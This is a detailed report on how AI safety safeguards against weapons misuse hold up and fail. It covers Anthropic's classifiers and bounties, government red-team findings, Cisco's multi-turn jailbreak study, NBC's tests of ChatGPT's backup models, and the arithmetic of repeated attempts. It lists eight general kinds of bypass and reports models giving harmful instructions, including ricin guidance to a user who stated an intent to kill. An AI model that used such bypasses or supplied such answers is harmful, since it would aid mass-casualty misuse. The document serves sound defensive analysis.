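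Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team of two) did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be universal and another to be borderline, because it had to be changed for some questions and, for the last question, needed parts of the answer. The other two participants used more than one technique to get through all the questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful methods included several ways of disguising the exchange from the output classifier.

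Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and closed the gaps. Both points are fair, but a real attacker isn't limited to a week and may have much more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

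The private bounty produced no universal bypass, while the public challenge, which involved roughly similar effort, produced one. This is about what one would expect if such bypasses were rare but findable. Anthropic had already warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal bypass, and said it would use the successful techniques to improve later versions. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's later summary, reports that a bug bounty found one universal bypass in the first generation, presumably referring to this challenge.

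### What government testers found

Two government bodies had much better access than the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST, tested successive versions of the classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what they received: prototypes of the safeguards, models with and without protection, documents on the system's design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. A tester can use the scores to see whether a small change to an attack brings it closer to working, even while the filter still blocks it.

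The testers found universal bypasses in more than one version. Some of their attacks disguised harmful text or broke it into harmless-looking pieces. Others used prompt injection, adding misleading material to the text that the classifiers read. The testers also built software that improves a weak attack step by step, and it produced a universal bypass.

Anthropic patched the prompt-injection weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised text. It also restructured the safeguards in response to one universal bypass, to address the whole class of attack. CyberScoop's news report *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described that bypass as too severe for a patch.

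Nearly all the public detail about these tests comes from Anthropic, the company being tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the testing led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for specifics. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same and adds that its testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate these failures, but outsiders can't tell how long each one took to find or how well the fixes held.

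In December 2025, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal bypasses in every system they had examined, and that the answers obtained through them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the bypasses had become harder to find. For two leading systems released six months apart, which AISI does not name, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal bypass for biological misuse in the earlier one and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection and gives Constitutional Classifiers as an example.

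### The successor of January 2026

Anthropic researchers describe the redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which they published in January and presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They trace the old system's main weaknesses to its use of two separate classifiers, one that checked the question and one that checked the answer. An attacker could spread the harmful meaning across the question and answer so that each looked innocent on its own.

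Such disguises also make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one bypass and 49% under another. A person who got past the filter this way would have received less reliable chemistry information. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two bypasses suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

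Their first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together as the model writes. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious bypasses, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. The researchers then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges, much as in OpenAI's two-stage filter.

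For the final version they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside Claude as it writes. The formula multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and gets a score for how harmful the exchange looks:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are Claude's internal values at the current token, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Because Claude already computes these internal values, the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example with Google's open-weight Gemma models, a separate small model would need over 20,000 times as much computation per token as the probe.

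A single odd word could produce a high score, so the system averages scores over recent tokens. Training also had to deal with harmful answers that open innocently, since the label covers the whole answer and a simple penalty would punish the probe for correctly finding nothing wrong in the first sentence. The researchers therefore gave most of the weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. When the averaged score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

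final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either did alone, and better than two separate classifiers. The filters Karne tested tended to miss the same requests. But using past attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did.

The researchers tested each design by having people try to get past it with eight CBRN questions. They counted a bypass as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it got answers to all eight. The table gives the results and the amount of computation each design uses relative to the older system.

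| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Universal bypasses | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version needs roughly 1% as much computing as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system of early 2025. The refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. During that month, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on to the larger classifier.

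The improvement in false positives is smaller than the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises (from 0.38% to 0.05%). The older system in the table, a later build than the one in the 2025 paper, was already down to 0.073%, and the final version refused slightly more than the two designs before it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a problem for a filter meant for chemistry and biology.

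The gain in robustness is likely but less certain than the gain in efficiency, because there were few high-risk bypasses. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 of them. If attempts were independent, chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is no evidence of a difference.

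### How far the protection reaches

The final version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming without a universal bypass. If testers of similar skill find such bypasses at random, at a steady rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 580 hours. People with better methods would have a different rate. For example, bounty participants found no universal bypass in the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

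Longer searches by stronger testers can't reveal much about subjects the filter was never meant to cover. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that bypassing one model took about five hours for the narrow set of biological requests the developer had chosen to defend, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests within the defended categories without any bypass. A filter trained on a list of chemical weapons won't necessarily recognise instructions for a conventional explosive. Adding explosives to the list would be simple, but the filter would probably then block more legitimate questions.

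The filter also has to be running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. No one needed to bypass the classifiers in those exchanges, which were separate from ordinary customers' traffic. Testing the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because the fault lay in where the company had applied them.

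Anthropic has since added a layer that may catch some of what the classifiers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, after each response, briefly assesses whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures are based on comparison with another AI system, they don't show how many harmful conversations both systems missed. But since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

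Outside testing depends on the company's consent. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to AISI. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that the decision had caused concern within the British government and at AISI. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic. These refusals removed a check that had repeatedly found what other testers missed, though they don't show that the newer filters are weaker.

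Anthropic has been building up its own testing instead. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 it had an automated system at least as good at finding bypasses as all its bounty participants together. The company compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers, using bounties that ran from April to September. It had set this goal because it expects attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including large state-backed teams.

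## Cisco's tests of fifteen models: the documented kinds of bypass

Anthropic's classifiers cover a short list of weapons subjects. On most other subjects, a model's response to a harmful request depends largely on its refusal training. Cisco, an American networking and security company, tested how well that training resists attacks. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang reported that attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. News stories about biological weapons later cited those figures, although the tests covered many kinds of harm, from murder to profanity.

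### What Cisco tested

The study covered 15 closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the trained parameters private. OpenAI made four of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano), Anthropic made five (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), Amazon made three (Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova 2 Lite), and Google made one (Gemini 3 Pro). xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was counted twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

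In the first test, each model received 2,006 prompts and gave one reply to each. In the second, the attacker could continue after a refusal, respond to what the model had written and change approach. This test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model.

Each attack counted as a success if the attacker achieved the objective and as a failure otherwise. Conley and Chang took these verdicts from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they did not explain how much of the judging was automated. The standard was probably broad. In an earlier study by the same team, a model failed if it produced "harmful or inappropriate content", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*. The verdicts also don't show whether an answer was accurate or detailed enough to use.

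The table shows ten of the 15 entries. The other five had conversation rates between 12% and 14%.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34 |
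| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26 |

The conversation rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. An average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could be considerably higher. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper about a defence, counts a whole conversation as a success if any reply in it complies, so its rates are not comparable with Cisco's.

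Conley and Chang estimate the uncertainty in each rate with a standard formula,

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of attacks. With about 466 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the margin is roughly 3 percentage points either way. But the formula assumes that attacks are independent, and attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If each conversation counted as only one observation, the margin would be about 6 points. The order of the seven models between 11% and 16% therefore means little, whereas Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning are too far above them for chance to explain.

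### What the numbers mean for weapons information

Cisco's own classification of harmful content, set out in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), has 25 categories. One covers weapons, including CBRN weapons, and others include animal abuse, scams, profanity and unauthorised legal advice. The range of 8% to 88% comes from attacks on a mixture of subjects, so a model could reach a high rate without giving any useful information about weapons.

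On single prompts, the attacks succeeded most often for hate speech (28%), profanity (26%) and specialised advice (23%). In the conversation test, which used different labels, they succeeded most often for murder (61%), and attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions succeeded 41% of the time.

Conley and Chang don't discuss a separate rate for chemical or biological weapons. The nearest category they mention is "bomb threats", where only 2 of 54 attacks succeeded. Judging by its label, this category covers threatening messages rather than instructions for making a bomb. They break down some conversation results by both model and category, but usually with only five attacks in each combination. With so few attacks, one extra success would raise a rate by 20 percentage points, so they warn against treating these figures as precise.

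The link to biological weapons comes from later reporting. In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. One successful demonstration per chatbot is evidence that such bypasses existed, but it doesn't establish how often they work. The 88% in the headline was the overall rate for Grok, which was not one of those three chatbots. The article also mentions experts who found some answers "dangerously accurate", but those answers came from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT, not from Cisco's tests.

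Cisco's rates might be too high or too low for questions about weapons. The researchers chose prompts partly for their high success rate, so the results overstate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. They also tested the underlying models without a finished product's content filters, which can make a large difference, as Anthropic's tests of its classifiers showed. Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that added guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", which fits those results.

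Cisco gives no rate for explosives instructions either. Federal investigators later tested whether AI would provide them and obtained plans for an explosive, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

### Eight kinds of bypass

Cisco's conversation attacks used five main strategies: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing a request after a refusal, splitting up a task and gradual escalation. Averaged across the models, each strategy succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. Success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. For every strategy, the success rate was at least 79 percentage points higher against the most vulnerable model than against the least vulnerable one.

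These strategies, together with those in Cisco's single-prompt tests and other published research, fall into eight broad kinds of bypass. The kinds overlap, and an attacker can combine them.

**False identity or purpose.** A user may claim to be a doctor or a safety inspector, which the model can't verify. Defenders can train the model to give such claims little weight when the possible harm is severe, or check professionals' identities outside the chat.

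**Fictional or professional framing** presents a request as part of a story or a supposed training exercise. A safeguard that responds to the harmless setting can fail, because a reader could use the same instructions in real life. Defenders therefore check whether the finished answer contains usable detail, whatever the setting.

**Rewording.** Milder language can hide a harmful request from a filter, and retraining on varied phrasings reduces the problem, as Karne found.

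Some bypasses **change the language or format** of a request. A model may understand a language or encoding that was rare in its refusal training, and a smaller filter may not understand it at all. Developers can add training examples in more languages and formats, or convert the text to a standard form before filtering it.

A user can **split a task** by asking for pieces that each look harmless and putting them together afterwards. Filters that read the whole conversation help, and so do later reviews of the account, but neither covers pieces that a user collects from different companies.

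In **gradual steering**, a conversation starts with a harmless question and moves towards a forbidden answer in small steps. Each message follows naturally from the last, so a filter that compares only neighbouring messages doesn't detect how far the subject has moved. Unlike with a split task, at least one reply eventually contains the harmful content, so checking each answer against a fixed standard may catch it.

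**Interference with system instructions.** A company that builds a chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions the user doesn't see. The model receives both the system prompt and the user's message as text, and it can't reliably distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). In a 2024 paper cited in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), OpenAI researchers proposed training models to prioritize privileged instructions. Developers can also run important checks in separate software, which a user's message can't rewrite.

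**Automated search.** Software can generate many versions of an attack and keep the ones that come closest to working. A filter that judges each version separately misses the pattern of near misses. Defenders look for accounts that trigger repeated blocks, and run similar software themselves to find weaknesses first. (A later section covers the effect of many attempts.)

Several of these defences use a second AI system to judge the text. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found this promising against attacks spread over several messages, but the judge has to be capable enough to follow a complicated attack, and a poorly designed judge will also block harmless conversations.

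### Why a model can refuse a question and then fail in conversation

Fewer than 3% of the single-prompt attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with about 25% of the attacks carried out over a conversation. One reason is probably that developers have had better tests for single-prompt attacks. HarmBench, a widely used safety test, covers 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts. Both use only single prompts, so a developer who relies on such tests can improve a model's score without learning how the model behaves ten messages into a conversation.

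Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model refuses, because it produces each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own answers. If the model has already answered questions on a subject helpfully, another helpful answer fits the pattern, and the next request may be only slightly more specific than the last. The model might have refused the same request as an opening question because it resembled the examples in its refusal training.

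Euronews (2025) described this effect as AI systems "forgetting" their safety measures during long conversations. It probably happens because safety training has less influence in situations that differ from the training examples. The conversation doesn't erase the training, since the model's parameters stay the same throughout.

A refusal can also show the attacker which part of a request caused the problem, and a partial answer can provide material for the next question. A conversation gives the attacker more chances to succeed, too. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one conversational attack may have a higher success rate than another simply because the attacker was allowed more attempts.

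*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* compared identical requests sent in one message and spread across several. Some succeeded only in one message and others only across several, so protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other. The models in that study are old, but it isolates the effect of structure better than Cisco's tests do. Cisco used different techniques and a different mix of subjects in its two tests, so the differences in its table reflect those factors as well as the effect of conversation.

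This may help explain why Amazon's three models did much worse on single prompts. They may have been especially vulnerable to the techniques in that set, some of which relied on disguised or unusual text. Their results also weaken Cisco's broader claim that attacks succeed more often in conversations than in single prompts. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), the team's earlier study of eight open-weight models, found that conversational attacks succeeded two to ten times as often. In a blog post about the newer study, Cisco said that the pattern held for closed models too. It held for most of them, but clearly not for Amazon's.

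The comparison between Grok's two modes is simpler, because the model and the tests were the same. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88% to 43%, and on single prompts from 34% to 24%. Reasoning may make the model more likely to detect where a conversation is heading, although Cisco did not test that explanation. The result comes from one model, so reasoning may not help others as much. Still, a business that chooses a setting for speed or cost could also greatly change the safety of its product.

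### The 15-point rule

Conley and Chang propose that a company should review a model by hand before deployment if

|conversation success rate − single-prompt success rate| > 15 percentage points.

The vertical bars mean the direction of the difference doesn't matter. The rule flags eight of the 15 entries. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok did worse in conversation, while the three Amazon models did worse on single prompts.

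The rule helps with a case like GPT-5.4. On single prompts it looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.7% compared with 2.2%, but its conversation rate was more than twice as high. A buyer who had only the single-prompt scores would have missed this.

But a large gap does not mean a high risk. The rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the study's lowest rate of successful attacks in conversation, and would pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. It also passes Claude Opus 4.5, although attacks on it succeeded about five times as often in conversation as in the other test. The rule can warn a buyer that one test is a poor substitute for the other, but the buyer still needs both rates. A buyer concerned about weapons would need both rates for weapons questions alone, because an average over many subjects could hide a large gap there.

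Cisco's two other proposals have a similar limitation. One is to publish success rates for all five conversation strategies with every new model. The other is to hold back a model for review if its results get more than 3 points worse on any of the three most successful single-prompt techniques or the three weakest content types. The weakest types in this study were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model could become much worse at refusing weapons questions without triggering that check.

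Cisco also reported that gaps tended to be wider at companies whose public statements emphasise capability than at those that emphasise safety. This is weak evidence about how priorities affect models, because it covers only five companies. Results also varied among OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.4 had a conversation rate of 25%, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had rates of 12% to 13%.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusions because it sells a security product, AI Defense, and says the study's methods and findings are meant to inform such products. In its blog post, Cisco argues that if no underlying model is safe against repeated attacks, businesses need protection outside the model, such as filters and monitoring. Anthropic's results with classifiers, not only Cisco's own findings, support that argument. But Cisco chose the prompts and decided what counted as success, and both choices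 affect how large the problem appears.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI did not immediately respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked them to comment on the study.

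## ChatGPT at scale: heavy use, repeated attempts and weaker backup models

Cisco made a few hundred attacks on each model in its conversation test. ChatGPT receives requests from a huge number of people, and at that scale its safeguards can fail in three ways that a small test would miss. Each needs a different remedy. Heavy traffic can exceed the capacity of checks that are slower and need more computing power. A person who is refused can try again hundreds of times. When a user reaches a usage limit, the service may pass later requests to a cheaper model that refuses less reliably.

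### Too much traffic for the expensive checks

Developers use the two-stage filters described earlier because a slow, careful check on all of ChatGPT's traffic would cost too much. With a cheap check in front, the average cost of checking a request is

average cost = c₁ + s × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and s the share of requests that the cheap check sends on. If the expensive check costs 100 times as much as the cheap one and s is 1%, the average is only twice the cost of the cheap check.

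The saving depends on s staying small. If a poisoning in the news leads many people to ask about the chemical involved, s might rise from 1% to 5%, and the expensive check would have five times as much work even if total traffic hadn't changed. A developer therefore needs spare capacity for surges of interest in one subject as well as for busy days.

When the compute-intensive check can't keep up, requests have to wait, and chatbot users notice a delay of a few seconds. The developer must decide in advance whether to let a request through ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed") if its check doesn't finish in time. Electric door locks involve the same choice, since a fire exit should unlock when the power fails but a bank vault should stay locked.

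In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, and the first filter flagged 95 of those along with about 5,000 harmless ones. If the second check breaks down, a system that fails open sends all 95 harmful requests on, and only the model's refusal training can stop them. A system that fails closed blocks all the flagged requests, including the roughly 5,000 harmless ones, which make up 0.5% of the traffic. For weapons questions, that tradeoff seems reasonable during a short outage.

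A breakdown of the first filter is much worse, because no earlier filter has sorted the traffic. Failing closed would then block 100 harmful requests but also refuse nearly a million harmless ones, effectively switching the chatbot off. A developer could instead keep a simpler spare filter, or temporarily switch the model to a stricter refusal boundary like the one OpenAI built into Astra.

OpenAI's internal monitor pauses the display of a suspicious answer until a separate check finishes, so a slow check would delay the answer. In its description of the monitor, OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the check never finishes.

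OpenAI has disclosed a coverage gap in a related system that monitors whether the model acts outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The company doesn't run this monitor on Chat Completions, one of the interfaces other companies' software uses to access its models. On another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks these requests, but it can't link them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

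The gap does not affect the biology and chemistry filters, which scan all conversations. It came from decisions about where to apply a safeguard, not from heavy traffic. Similar decisions left 133 million exchanges at Anthropic without bioweapon classifiers.

### NBC's tests of ChatGPT's backup model

In October 2025, journalists showed how much a backup model can matter. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes tests of four OpenAI models plus GPT-5, the flagship at the time. Using a single prompt that any user could send, the journalists obtained hundreds of responses with instructions related to explosives and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They did not publish the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

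| Model | Role in October 2025 | Attempts | Success rate of the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's flagship | 20 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's backup after a usage limit | Not published | 49% |
| o4-mini | Older model, still available in ChatGPT | Not published | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free to download | 250 in total | 97.2% (243 successes) |

NBC News confirmed that ChatGPT switched to GPT-5-mini when users reached certain limits. The limit was 10 messages in five hours for free users and 160 in three hours for Plus subscribers, so a free user could easily reach the backup model in an afternoon. OpenAI had disclosed the arrangement in its GPT-5 system card, writing that "a mini version of each model handles remaining queries". The card lists two mini models, and NBC did not specify which one it had tested.

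If 20% of harmful requests reached the backup, and the backup failed 49% of the time while the flagship never failed, the service would fail on about 10% of harmful requests (0.2 × 0.49). The risk from a determined attacker is higher than this average because the attacker needs only one weak model. The flagship's perfect score was therefore a poor measure of ChatGPT's overall safety.

GPT-5's score is also less certain than it looks, because a model that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 20 times in a row. Like Cisco's figures, the percentages for the other models combine several subjects, since NBC's questions ranged from making a poison to defrauding a bank. NBC also tried the bypass on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined, though a different bypass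 might have worked.

Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's bioweapons answers for NBC. She found that many individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and probably would not work as a complete set of instructions.

NBC had sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited reports of weaknesses in August. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm breaks the company's rules and that users who do so repeatedly might be banned. The spokesperson added that OpenAI constantly refines its models and regularly holds events to find weaknesses, but none of this explained why the backup model was so much weaker than the flagship.

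OpenAI has replaced its flagship model several times since these results. The most recent change came in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Later that month OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three resist bypasses far better than their predecessors, but the cheaper two are still weaker than Astra. The table gives OpenAI's biology results with the production filters off.

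| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe requests, general test | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Refusals of severe requests, adversarial prompts | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Harmless requests not needlessly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The cheaper GPT-6 models look about as safe as Astra on the general test. They differ only on prompts that other AI systems designed to bypass safeguards, where GPT-6 Luna failed 27% of the time and Astra 1.8%. A company that checked its backup model only with the general test would have missed most of this weakness. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

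Good filters can compensate for a weaker backup model, but the developer can't always reuse the flagship's filters. Filters that read a model's internal activity need separate training because the patterns differ between models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models, rather than the newer set for Astra. A backup is also usually less capable, so the answers that get through may be less useful.

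### Why a low failure rate is not enough

Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a safeguard stops an average of 999 out of every 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

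| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a safeguard becomes ten times as reliable, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but a small one for software that sends requests automatically.

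By the same formula, an attacker would need far fewer attempts to get past a weaker backup model. If attempts were independent and succeeded as often as the adversarial prompts in OpenAI's test, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 39 attempts on Astra, 4 on GPT-6 Sol and 3 on GPT-6 Luna. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real products also have filters and the test prompts came from systems built to find weaknesses.

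Even if no user is especially persistent, a developer with a very good safeguard and a very large number of users should expect some dangerous answers to get out. If 1,000 people each make one attempt, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, one of them will succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Why attempts are not independent

Attempts at the same request can have different outcomes because a model normally chooses its words with some randomness. That may be partly why the bypass worked on GPT-5-mini about half the time. But the chance of success also varies with the request and the technique, which can make the formula badly wrong.

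Suppose that nine out of ten attackers use a technique that never works, and the tenth uses one that works 1% of the time. The average success rate is again 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts each, the tenth attacker has almost certainly succeeded and the other nine have not, so a randomly chosen attacker has a 10% chance of success, compared with 63% under the formula. Such differences always make the formula overestimate a typical attacker's chance of success, but they also make a few attackers much more dangerous than average.

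Learning has the opposite effect, because someone who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed. If the chance starts at 0.1% and rises by just 0.01 percentage points with every failure, the attacker has about a 45% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 10% without learning. According to NBC News, researchers and frequent users have also publicly documented thousands of bypasses, so one person's success can lead to many more from accounts with no history of failed attempts.

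OpenAI tests its models against automated attackers that send several messages and change their strategy in response to the model's answers. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training.

Because repeated attempts leave a record, a developer can also act against the account. Suppose every failed attempt has a probability b of leading to a ban. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or lose the account then succeeds with probability

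p / (p + b − p × b).

With p = 0.1% and b = 1%, an attacker has about a 9% chance of getting a dangerous answer, even with unlimited attempts. If the developer raises b to 5%, the chance falls to about 2%. A modest chance of detection can therefore reduce the risk more than a large improvement in the filter, as long as the developer detects the pattern before the model gives a dangerous answer.

Bans are much less effective if the attacker can easily open another account. With ten accounts, the chance in the first example rises from 9% to about 61%. This is why OpenAI tries to find a banned person's other accounts. The calculation also doesn't account for attackers who imitate ordinary users, spread their questions over several companies' chatbots, or succeed on the first try.

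### The Wall Street Journal's account of real users

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal described what appeared to be real attempts to obtain dangerous information, unlike the tests by NBC's journalists. The newspaper found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

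The Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI found these users. Pearl thought the Journal's account strongly implied that they were members of the public rather than testers, though that doesn't show how many of them meant to hurt anyone.

Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also reports that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the instructions.

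Summaries of the investigation differ on how many people got such answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) implies that all of the hundreds of people received detailed and workable instructions. According to The Decoder, only some did, which fits better with the experts' finding that some of the exchanges were accurate. Without the number of refusals, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these accounts.

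In *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, 김 (2026) described a user who asked ChatGPT early in 2026 how to make ricin, a toxin banned by international treaty. The user said the poison was for killing their parents, and ChatGPT still gave detailed instructions. Most safeguards struggle because people hide their purpose, but this user stated it openly, which makes the case hard to explain as a clever bypass.

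OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it judges them to be credible, real-world dangers. CybersecAsia noted that no US federal law requires AI companies to report such questions. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. It isn't clear whether a user's question about poison would count as an incident.

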